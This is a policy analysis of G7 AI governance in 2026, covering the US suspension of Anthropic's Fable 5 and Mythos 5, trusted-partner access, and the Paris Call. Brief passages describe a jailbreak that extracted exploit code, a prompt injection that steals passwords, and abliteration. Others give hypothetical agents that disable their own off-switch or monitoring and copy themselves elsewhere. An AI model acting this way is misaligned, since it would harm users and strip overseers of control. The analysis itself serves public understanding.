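The framework's supporters value it as a common format for companies in many countries. *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025), from the business lobby group Business at OECD, called it a "promising potential tool" for coherent global governance and stressed that companies report "on a voluntary basis at the discretion of individual organizations". The group's support is unsurprising, since its members would save money if one set of answers satisfied several governments, but smaller firms would benefit too.

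Another argument for the voluntary approach is political. Every G7 member could accept a questionnaire that companies are free to ignore, but the members would probably have struggled to agree on a compulsory one. In May, American reservations weakened even a non-binding passage on data centres. On the October talks, 春夏冬 similarly argues that using an existing scheme lets the G7 avoid a new contest over who designs and leads an international body.

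A voluntary scheme can also attract governments outside the G7. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which began in May 2024 for governments that support the process, had 69 countries and the EU as members by August 2026. A separate Partners' Community of companies and other organisations had 52 members by October. The Friends Group adopted an action plan at a meeting in Tokyo in March 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by CAIDP, a civil society group that belongs to the Partners' Community. The plan consists of voluntary activities such as workshops, seminars and studies of how the framework fits with national rules.

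Companies from Friends Group countries don't necessarily have access to the framework. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues counted 13 member countries whose organisations were ineligible under the rules, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. Three of the 13, however, were EU states whose position was unclear.

Supporters' claim that the reports are comparable is weaker, because most of the first round's reports weren't. Some companies may prefer it that way. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first participants and met objections when they suggested ranking or scoring the reports. A company with weak safeguards has an obvious reason to object, but a small firm could also fear losing points for questions that don't apply to it. The OECD plans to analyse the reports filed under version 2.0, which should show whether the new form has made comparison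 easier.

Voluntary reporting may still help prepare for compulsory rules. Saeri and colleagues cite climate reporting, where companies' inconsistent voluntary disclosures led to a common framework and then to legal requirements. After Britain required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 per cent relative to European peers. The same approach would be harder for AI, because companies can report emissions in tonnes but have no agreed unit for the risk that a model will help an attacker.

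## The leaders' summit at Évian in June and access to American models

The G7 digital ministers wrote in May about getting more people to use AI. By the time the G7 leaders met at Évian-les-Bains on 15 June, Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, had shut off its two newest models for everyone, after the US government ordered it to block foreigners from using them on security grounds. Access to American models became a main subject of the leaders' talks on AI, but they left it out of their written statement on frontier models.

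### One paragraph in a statement on growth

The leaders issued no separate statement on AI. France's president, Macron (2026), listed the summit's nine texts in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*. Their subjects include cancer, Ebola, migrant smuggling and children's safety online. The G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) is mainly about energy, trade and the global economy. One of its paragraphs is mostly about frontier models and ends with quantum technology.

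The leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss emerging opportunities and potential risks" from AI with financial supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies, and to consider AI's effects on productivity and jobs. They asked the finance track's Cyber Expert Group to share more information and identify good practice "as appropriate". They also encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk more with existing G7 groups. They set no deadline for this work.

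The leaders barely described the risks. They mentioned the financial sector, but neither cyberattacks nor weapons, both of which the digital ministers had named in May. They gave work to the Cyber Expert Group, which suggests that they had hacking in mind. Security specialists thought Anthropic's Mythos models could speed up attacks on banks, according to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Finance ministers also had a working group ready to do the work.

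Another Reuters report, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* in iTnews, described the statement as a pledge of closer coordination. That is fair, but the leaders used the verbs "ask" and "encourage", and they mostly asked for more discussion.

*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter 2026) points out that the leaders also agreed at Évian to share data, "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. That wording isn't in the growth statement and probably comes from one of the narrower texts, perhaps the one on children online. It may therefore have little to do with frontier models.

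Macron described a more ambitious agreement to reporters, saying the leaders would build a "platform for discussion and cooperation" among democracies. It would set common standards and share what its members learned about cybersecurity, and ministers would meet in September to finalise the work. "This is exactly what we have agreed upon," he said. But this was the host's own account, much like a chair's statement. The platform is not in the growth statement, so the United States accepted no wording about it there.

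### The order to keep foreigners out

On 2 June, a week before Anthropic released the models, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" received them. The order bars reading the scheme as authority for compulsory licensing.

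Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different restrictions, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations for defensive work, such as finding flaws in their own software.

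The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers, including Americans.

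The order was an export control. Such controls usually restrict what leaves the country, but American rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", so an export rule could apply to a Canadian engineer working in San Francisco.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

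Anthropic argued that this was too minor to justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It tested several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same code. It also argued that no developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak, so applying the same standard to others would stop almost every new release. Anthropic stood to lose sales and ran these tests itself, so its account isn't neutral. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

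Officials defended the order in more general terms. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wrote that some things were "more important than revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation", a reference to Anthropic's planned stock market listing. She added "America First. Always", LBC reported. A White House official told Reuters that the administration had open communication with its allies and would address the security concerns about the model.

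Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the US government for using export law for a purpose it wasn't designed for, and for acting only after customers had started using the models. The article also said the government's motives were hard to judge because of its earlier quarrels with Anthropic.

The Commerce Department lifted its export controls in two stages. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). On 30 June he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

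| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | The general public | A small group of selected organisations |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Selected US organisations |
| 1 July | The general public, worldwide | Selected US organisations, with talks continuing on others |

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding work more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work with its testers, and computing power for their research. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department, particularly on access by foreigners.

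### The "trusted partners" idea

At the summit's opening dinner on 15 June, several delegations discussed a way round the restrictions with American representatives, mainly Lutnick. Three diplomatic sources told Reuters that the idea was to give selected "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The *Financial Times* reported it first, in an article quoted by Newsquawk.

One of the sources said that the partners could be countries or companies. If Italy were a trusted partner, any Italian hospital or bank might be able to use the models. If the partners were companies, a large Milan bank might get access while a small hospital, or even Italy's cybersecurity agency, did not.

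The diplomats gave no conditions for joining. Reuters described the purpose as stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China, so a partner would presumably have to keep the models away from those rivals. Washington would make the final decision, because Anthropic needed its permission to serve any foreigners. According to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*, the sensitive part of the talks was who decides which states and companies to trust.

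Until the order, the companies had largely decided for themselves who could use their models. Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water, so they could look for flaws in their systems. According to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI was arranging access to a comparable model for NATO and for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. For some of the Europeans at the dinner, the scheme would therefore have restored access that their organisations had just lost.

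Trump's executive order had also already used the phrase "trusted partners", to mean organisations that developers and the government choose together for early access to help protect critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. The order has no provision for allied governments. Someone who heard that Washington was setting up a trusted partner programme could easily have mistaken a domestic scheme for the one that diplomats had discussed at Évian.

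The leaders returned to the subject at a working lunch on 17 June. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were due to attend, along with those of smaller companies such as France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere and Japan's Sakana AI (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Every G7 country had at least one AI company due to attend, which gave governments outside the United States a chance to show that they had developers of their own.

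Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, asked the American government for access to its country's best AI models, which it had just cut off. Europe and America use each other's technology and have connected financial systems, she said, so it was in their "mutual interest" for Europeans to use the models safely, as The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported. She also tactfully praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly, according to Reuters.

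The mood was friendlier than the dispute might suggest. According to the Politico report *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026), the leaders and executives agreed that the West should cooperate to rein in the most capable models and keep China at bay. WGAU reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for an international forum to set testing standards and analyze risks impartially. Neither proposal settled which allied countries would get American models.

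### Access since the summit

Customers abroad could use Fable 5 again from 1 July. Mythos 5 took longer, and Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still working with the government to extend access to more partners, including international ones.

By then the government was involved in the release of other companies' models too. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of trusted partners, and it told the government who they were. Altman called the limited release "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts.

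In mid-July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which organisations could use the latest models. A White House official denied that the administration gave approvals for releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, argues that the voluntary scheme now works like a licensing system. The denial may be legally accurate, but a company that had watched Anthropic lose two models for more than two weeks would have good reason to treat a request as an order.

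The administration completed its framework for frontier models in early August but had no plans to publish it. The framework reportedly exempts American open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The exemption is odd if the aim is to keep dangerous abilities from foreigners, since developers can't check the nationality of people who download a model. It may reflect how hard open models are to control, or a judgement that they were less capable.

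An American trusted partner programme did follow, but it is for companies that want models before their public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as highly sought after in corporate America. Macron had expected progress on wider access within weeks of the summit, but the position of allied governments was still uncertain months later. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unresolved whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

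### Protection from misuse and control of a strategic technology

The governments at Évian used "security" to mean both protecting people from dangerous uses of AI and keeping a strategic technology away from rival states. The same model can raise both concerns, but they lead to different rules. A hospital in Lyon needs as much protection from hackers who misuse a model as one in Ohio does, but if the model is a national asset, the United States can grant or refuse the French hospital access to it.

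The United States argues that, to prevent misuse, someone has to check a powerful model before criminals get hold of it. Trump's executive order would give government testers early access to models, help rural hospitals and local utilities obtain defensive tools, and set up a clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws. Repairs to widely used software would also protect users abroad who install them.

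Europeans accept much of that argument, but think it supports sharing the models. Attackers work across borders, and a European bank that can't find its own security flaws may put American banks at risk. Macron wanted governments' security agencies to cooperate directly. Britain's AI Security Institute had already helped in this way, as one of the bodies that tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. On its face, the June order then barred British testers from the model they had helped to check.

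The American case for strategic control is that the country's lead in AI is a source of power and that rivals will try to steal the technology. The executive order refers to protecting American intellectual property from "adversaries" and to "global AI dominance". When Lutnick eased the restrictions in June, a Commerce Department spokesman said officials had worked to keep America the global leader in AI "while safeguarding our security". The United States had long restricted exports of AI chips, but The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* called restrictions on the models a newer and sharper instrument, which applied even to citizens of close allies.

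Macron also wanted to keep frontier models from authoritarian regimes, so Europe's quarrel with Washington was mainly about which countries to exclude. The June order treated German and Chinese citizens alike, and it made American control over the supply of AI a security concern for America's allies. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said on his way to Évian that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" and that the suspension showed a need to "build out and diversify". The European Commission is planning large computing centres partly because of this concern.

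The way the dispute ended suggests that misuse was the main concern, at least for Fable 5. The government let foreigners back in after Anthropic had installed a better classifier, which does nothing to keep American technology in American hands. The ban itself looks like a measure of strategic control, since a jailbreak works equally well for criminals of any nationality. But officials may have chosen export law, which sorts people by nationality, because it was the quickest power available. The gradual return of Mythos 5, with American organisations first, fits strategic control better.

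Strategic control can also conflict with the administration's wish to export American AI. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* argued that the administration had "set fire to its own strategy" of spreading American systems abroad. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) reported that the export programme was still in its early stages in August, with 78 applications from industry. It also noted that several Chinese open-weight models were by then competing near the frontier. A foreign company that fears another sudden suspension could choose one of those models because American officials cannot switch them off.

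European governments kept cooperating with Washington despite the dispute. In late June, while limits on the models were still in force, the EU and several of its members joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of critical minerals and other materials for AI. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concluded that allies would have to get used to being trusted partners "only in some cases".

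The United States has kept tightening its controls on chips. On 16 November, five days after the foreign ministers published their declaration, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported a new Commerce Department rule that restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries.

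## The finance and digital ministers' meetings of October

The G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok on 15 October and discussed how frontier models could harm banks. Japan announced afterwards that the finance track would rehearse for an AI-related crisis. The digital ministers met online on 20 October to discuss the security of the models. France then issued a chair's statement that raised the option of a new high-level group to coordinate the G7's response to such a crisis.

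### The finance ministers' exercises

Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said on 16 October that the G7 intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, EconoTimes reported. In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an invented crisis without anyone attacking a real computer. A facilitator might tell them that customers of two large banks can't log in and ask what they would do, then add that a third bank, in another country, has the same fault, so they have to revise their plans.

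This kind of exercise tests people and procedures. It might show that an official in Rome has an old phone number for her counterpart in Ottawa, or that a regulator can't legally send a bank's confidential report abroad. Banks also pay testers to try to break into their systems, because the exercise can't show whether their defences would stop an attack.

Some press accounts blurred this difference. The headline of Kommersant's *Страны G7 проведут ИИ-стресс-тесты для банков* (2026) referred to "AI stress tests" for banks, but a bank stress test is normally a calculation of whether a bank could survive heavy losses. Radiocor's *G7: comunicato, discussioni su rischi AI per settore finanziario* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, described exercises to assess how dangerous frontier AI agents are, which would require researchers to test the agents themselves.

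AI would make such a crisis harder to manage mainly by leaving officials less time. According to EconoTimes, it can shorten the path from finding a flaw to exploiting it, and a shared supplier can spread one incident to many financial firms. Suppose a model finds a flaw in payment software that 40 banks use. If criminals need weeks to work out an attack, the banks can test a patch before installing it, but if criminals need only hours, the banks must either install the patch untested or leave the flaw open. Untested software can do a lot of damage even without an attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

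Katayama had called for prompt patching at the finance ministers' meeting in Paris on 18 May, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). According to the agency's *Summary of the Joint Press Conference by Minister Katayama* (2026), she reported the next day that the ministers had agreed to exchange more information among experts and identify best practices, citing Anthropic's Mythos as a reason.

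The planned scenarios resemble the cyber catastrophes that insurers have modelled for years, according to *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026). Insurers fear an attack that reaches many customers through one supplier, because all the claims arrive together. Financial regulators have a similar worry, because a healthy bank can usually lend to one in trouble, but not if the same attack has hit both.

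The finance track's Cyber Expert Group finished an exercise on 18 May about a large cyberattack across G7 countries. According to the U.S. Treasury (2026), the exercise tested improvements that the group had identified since a similar one in 2024, and the group has adopted a long-term strategy to hold such exercises more often. The exercises that Katayama announced may therefore continue this series, with AI added to the scenario. The group had taken up AI by October 2025, when HM Treasury (2025) published the group's statement encouraging governments to address AI's cybersecurity risks and to work with companies and academics.

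It is unclear how firmly the ministers committed to the new exercises. Sellers wrote that they had signed off on them, and Colliander (2026), in *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*, reported a decision in Bangkok, citing Katayama's remarks to Reuters. The French presidency's communiqué, as quoted by Radiocor, was more cautious, stating that the ministers "discussed" the effect of frontier models on cyber risks and ways to improve collective preparedness. Radiocor concluded that this only partly confirmed the *Financial Times* report.

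The evidence that the ministers agreed to the exercises therefore comes mostly from Katayama. Her word is good evidence, since she took part in the meeting and ministers can agree to an exercise much more easily than to a rule. But she also had an interest in presenting the talks as a success. In July she had said that the G7 would discuss AI defence standards and that she hoped to act as a bridge between the United States and Europe, according to Adnkronos' *Japan’s Katayama Says G7 to Discuss AI Defense Standards* (2026). Standards would be more demanding than exercises, since the ministers might have to agree, for example, on how many hours a bank has to install an urgent patch.

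By 17 October, officials had not announced a date. The value of the exercises will also depend on who takes part. An AI developer may be the first to notice a customer using its model to attack banks, and it can close the customer's account. It can't do that if the attackers have downloaded an open-weight model and are running it on their own computers. In July, Katayama worried that attackers might exploit future Chinese models, many of which may be open-weight, so an exercise would be too easy if an American company could end the attack by closing an account.

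### Risks from the models and from their users

The French minister for AI and digital affairs hosted the digital ministers' online meeting on 20 October. Only the G7 members and the OECD discussed AI security. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined for the other subject, protecting children online. France then issued a chair's statement on the security of frontier models. 春夏冬's account of it draws on the Japanese government's provisional translation, so the exact strength of some verbs is uncertain.

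France sorted the risks by whether they come from the models or from malicious users. Risks from the models include cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. In one such cybersecurity problem, an AI agent reads a web page where an attacker has hidden instructions, and follows them by sending the attacker its owner's passwords.

An example of unintended behaviour is an agent assigned to keep a website online, which might disable the tool engineers use to switch the agent off, because it can't do its job while it is off. The engineers keep control if they notice and cut the power, but they lose it if the agent is also running somewhere they can't reach. France's wording allows for this difference, since it treats loss of control as a possible result of unintended behaviour.

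For malicious users, France listed cyber activity and the development of chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The digital ministers named the same three kinds of weapon in May, and they also left out nuclear weapons. Hacking appears on both sides of France's division because a model can be an attacker's target or tool. Better protection of the model helps when it is the target, but when it is the tool, the developer also has to work out which customers are dangerous.

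The statement explicitly mentions loss of control, which goes further than the "design flaws" in the May declaration. But it was a chair's statement, so the United States may never have accepted the phrase.

The ministers discussed how to manage these risks while development continues. 春夏冬 contrasts this with Communist members of Japan's parliament, who asked their government to urge other countries to pause or ban development of the most advanced AI. France also stressed the benefits of AI for productivity, public services, science and medicine.

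### What developers could do and what governments would share

According to the chair's statement, the ministers discussed measures that providers of frontier models could take to identify, assess and reduce risks. The measures would apply at every stage of development, and France specified that this includes the time before a model is deployed and released on the market.

That timing matters most for open-weight models, which no developer can recall, but also for others. If a company finds out after release that its model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, it can switch the model off but can't take back the instructions the model has already given.

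春夏冬's account doesn't list the measures, but they may well resemble those in the Hiroshima code of conduct, such as tests before release and protection of model weights. The ministers discussed what providers "could" do, and France didn't report an agreement that providers must take these measures or that a government should check whether they do.

France reported that the discussion had shown that members' approaches were converging. This is partly true, since the United States, Britain and the EU all want to examine risky models early, but their powers differ greatly. EU law imposes duties on providers, while President Trump's June executive order describes early government access as voluntary, so a company could satisfy the American scheme and still break European law.

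The chair's statement is firmer on information, calling for a coordinated and convergent approach among G7 members to understanding, identifying and sharing information about risks and incidents involving frontier models. At present, two governments might disagree about whether an event counts as an incident. If an agent copies itself to another computer during a test but engineers stop it within a minute, one government might log a near miss and another might regard the test as a success. It would then be hard to tell from their totals which country's models were more dangerous.

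Even with a common definition, governments will sometimes have good reasons to withhold information. A detailed warning about a software flaw helps attackers until engineers have fixed the flaw. A developer may fear giving trade secrets to a rival's home government, and an intelligence agency may not want to reveal how it learned of an attack. A workable arrangement would probably need several levels of detail, so that governments could quickly warn partners that a model was dangerous without explaining how to abuse it.

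The US order against Anthropic's models in June shows why this would be useful. By Anthropic's account, the order gave no details of the security concern. With an agreed procedure, Washington could have told British or Japanese officials what kind of jailbreak it was worried about, and they could have judged whether their own hospitals and banks were at risk. But France proposed voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts, which would not have obliged Washington to explain anything.

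France wanted to build on existing work rather than start a new institution. It listed the international network of government bodies that evaluate advanced AI, several standards organisations (two of them European, ETSI and CEN-CENELEC), the OECD's working party on AI governance, and the Hiroshima reporting framework. These organisations are suited to defining an incident or comparing tests, but they tend to work over months or years, so they would be little help to officials who had to respond to an attack within hours.

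### The option of a high-level group

France raised the option of a dedicated high-level group to ease coordination between the G7's tracks in emergencies. The group could act when a frontier model was involved in a serious, fast-moving incident that affected several policy areas. In a footnote, France listed four existing channels, which belong to different parts of government.

If criminals used a frontier model to find a flaw in software that banks and hospitals share, officials in each channel might learn a different part of what happened.

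| Existing channel | Track or members | What its officials might hear first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital and technology working group | Digital track | The AI developer reports that a customer has got round its model's safeguards |
| Cybersecurity working group | National cybersecurity agencies and centres | The software's maker reports a flaw and is preparing a patch |
| Cyber Expert Group | Cyber specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities | Several banks report failed payments |
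| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Foreign affairs track | An ally suspects that the attackers work for a hostile state |

Officials could then make matters worse while doing their own jobs properly. The cybersecurity agencies might keep the flaw secret until the patch was ready. Financial regulators who hadn't heard about it might tell the banks to restart their systems, which would let the attackers back in. A foreign ministry might accuse a government of the attack, unaware that the AI developer had traced the account to an ordinary criminal gang. Officials would have time to share what they knew if the attack took three weeks to spread, but they might not if a model helped the attackers spread it in an afternoon.

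The channels are partly connected. In the English text of the May declaration, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the digital ministers acknowledged that the cybersecurity group's work had informed their discussions on AI. That work includes a list of the minimum component information that should accompany an AI system. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) explains that Germany and Italy negotiated the list, which should help people find vulnerabilities quickly. A hospital could use it to check whether its AI system contains a component newly found to be faulty. But groups that read each other's documents may still have no way to contact each other outside working hours.

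The June order came on a Friday evening and involved all four areas. It concerned a jailbreak, an AI developer's product, software that organisations were using to protect power and water systems, and the rights of foreign citizens. The G7 leaders could discuss it in person because they happened to be meeting in France three days later, but they can't count on that timing again.

A high-level group could still fail to help. Without a G7 secretariat, each year's host would have to keep the contact list current and call the meeting. Senior officials may also be slower than specialists because they need briefing first, and each government would have to decide who spoke for it. 春夏冬 argues that Japan would need to settle an arrangement across its ministries in advance to take part in a discussion from the start. A modest version might work best, with one named official in each country who has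 a deputy and the authority to wake up the others.

According to the chair's statement, the members considered several possible ways of strengthening coordination, including the group. France did not announce that the G7 had created the group, and 春夏冬's account includes no membership, budget or starting date for it.

The idea may have come from earlier plans for something larger. One was the platform for democracies that Macron had promised at Évian. He had planned a meeting in September to finalise it, and the digital ministers' meeting in October, officially a follow-up to the summit, may have been that meeting held a month late. Another was an organisation to deal with AI safety, which Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 22 September he had discussed with his counterparts abroad, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*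 (2026). A permanent organisation could employ its own experts, which a group of busy officials could not, but it would need money and an agreement on who ran it.

### Developments in November

French and Japanese officials discussed AI security in Tokyo on 5 November, during regular talks on digital policy. The equivalent item at their previous meeting, in December 2024, was called just "AI". France presented the results of the G7 digital ministers' meetings, and Japan described its work on AI security and the Hiroshima AI Process. Japan's announcement of the talks included no new agreement or joint project, according to 日本時事新聞's *日仏ICT政策協議、約1年11か月ぶりに東京で開催 AIセキュリティや量子技術を議論* (2026).

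The newspaper still described the high-level group as an option on 14 November. Four days earlier, Barrot had called for coordination that included foreign ministers. His call also suggests that the group was not yet operating, since it would have included them through the Ise-Shima Cyber Group. France can keep pressing for the group until its presidency ends in December. Japan will host the next in-person meeting of the Hiroshima process's Friends Group in Tokyo on 17 and 18 February 2027, but most of that group's members are outside the G7.

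## The Paris Call for AI safety and security, signed on 9 November

On 9 November, as the G7 foreign ministers began talks in Paris, President Macron hosted a separate meeting on AI at the Élysée Palace. About 50 people took part in person or by video, including heads of government, researchers and the leaders of large AI companies, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. Some of the governments and companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration about testing frontier models, taking responsibility for them and sharing information when something goes wrong.

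Each government and company could decide for itself whether to sign the Paris Call, whereas the foreign ministers' declaration needed unanimity. The signatories could therefore describe developers' duties in detail without first persuading the United States. Heads of state and government signed for the countries, and chief executives signed for the companies.

The two texts are easy to confuse because they share a city and a week, and because of the Dutch title "Paris Declaration". France has also used the name "Paris Call" for a 2018 declaration on security in cyberspace and for a text on European competitiveness. The competitiveness text came out on 2 December 2026, the same day as Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), an announcement about AI research. Élysée's *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026), which is about AI and children, came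 out the day after the AI safety call was signed.

Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported three days beforehand that Macron had invited European AI researchers and practitioners under the label "Global Tech Thinkers". According to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the participants also included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Brad Smith of Microsoft and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference on international cooperation, opened in the city the same day.

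### Who promised what

The Paris Call makes three main commitments, but the signatories also "recognize", "acknowledge" and consider "exploring" many other things. The table sorts the main points by who has to act and how firmly they promised to.

| Who | Commit or agree to | Only recognise, acknowledge or explore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All signatories | A common framework for evaluating models; publishing test findings that aren't sensitive; complying with national safety standards; sharing information and early warnings | The value of better incident reporting; whether a new cooperation mechanism would help |
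| Governments | Confidential channels for whistleblowers | The need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage |
| Developers | Disclosing what models can do and their known risks; supporting independent evaluation where appropriate; being able to shut models down; working on clear internal governance | The risk of people removing a model's safeguards; the importance of constant monitoring and red-teaming |

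A government or company can break a commitment, which seems hard to do with a promise to recognise something. But several of the commitments have conditions that leave the signatories a lot of freedom, and none has a deadline or a penalty.

### Tests that others can compare

The first commitment is for policymakers, researchers and developers to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is meant to cover both misuse and loss of control, and to build on existing ones.

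Small differences in method can change a test's result. A model that fails a hacking task on its first attempt may succeed on its fiftieth, or when the testers give it better tools. If British testers allow one attempt and Japanese testers allow fifty, they may reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A common framework would have to settle such details and update them as models improve.

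The signatories want the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to help make methods and results comparable. The G7 digital ministers turned to the same network in May. The United States helped found it, so American government testers could contribute to the technical work even though their government did not sign the call.

In the text from the Government of the Netherlands, the signatories also "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create a public repository. This is one of the easier promises to check, since it will be clear in a year whether the repository exists. The published findings could also fill a gap in the Hiroshima reports, in which companies rarely give test scores.

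What gets shared depends largely on who decides what is sensitive. A detailed account of how testers got a model to explain a nerve agent should stay secret, but a company might also want to withhold an embarrassing score. The signatories set no rule for telling these cases apart. They wrote only that the repository "could" include red-teaming protocols and stress-test results.

### Independent evaluation and the off switch

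In the second commitment, on responsibility, all the signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities establish or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and evaluation by independent third parties. This is probably the strongest language in the Paris Call, but how much it requires depends on what standards the authorities have set, and where they have set none, companies have nothing to comply with. A company selling a frontier model in France already has duties under EU law. In the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are based, President Trump's June order made early government testing voluntary on paper.

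Developers made a weaker promise about independent evaluation in the part that applies only to them. They will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already works with outside evaluators may not have to change anything, and one that considers an outside test inappropriate could refuse it and still claim to have kept the promise.

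The commitment to shut models down is more specific. Developers promise fail-safe mechanisms to stop "model operations within their control", including during training and internal use, so the commitment also covers models that the public has never seen. Anthropic showed in June that a company can switch off a commercial service quickly, when it disabled two models for every customer. Stopping a model used inside the company could be harder, because if engineers rely on it to write code and run their servers, it may have access to the systems they would use to stop it.

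The words "within their control" leave out some of the most worrying cases, such as downloaded open-weight models and copies that an AI agent has put on another company's machines. The signatories also gave "restrictions" and "pauses" as examples of fail-safe mechanisms, so a company might claim to comply without being capable of a full shutdown.

The Paris Call does not specify when a developer must use these mechanisms. If a model disabled its monitoring software during training, one company might stop the run for a month while another fixed the software and carried on. Both would have kept the promise, because both had an off switch.

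Developers were also careful about open-weight models. They acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Someone who has the model's weights compares its internal activity when it refuses and when it complies, finds the pattern associated with refusing, and edits the weights to suppress it. The edited model may work almost as well as before, but it will answer questions it used to reject. The signatories did not promise a remedy, and they wanted to preserve the benefits of open-weight models for research. This caution suits Mistral AI, which releases open-weight models, and Hugging Face, which hosts them.

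The governments recognised that laws should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. For example, if criminals in one country used an American model to shut down a Norwegian hospital, its patients would need to know whom they could sue and in which country's courts. The governments did not commit to passing such laws. They also said clear liability would benefit AI companies by giving them legal certainty.

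### Incident reports and whistleblowers

In the third part, the signatories commit to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but then weaken that commitment considerably. They recognise the value of better reporting, and of looking into whether a new way of cooperating would be useful and how much it should cover. They haven't agreed that they need a new mechanism or what it would do.

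They were clearer about what they would like to share. The list covers serious cyber incidents, incidents in which people lose control of an AI system, and early signs of serious harm. The information could pass between companies, between governments, or between the two. A company that notices an agent trying to copy itself could warn its competitors before their agents do the same, but it might not want to, because the warning would also reveal a fault in its product.

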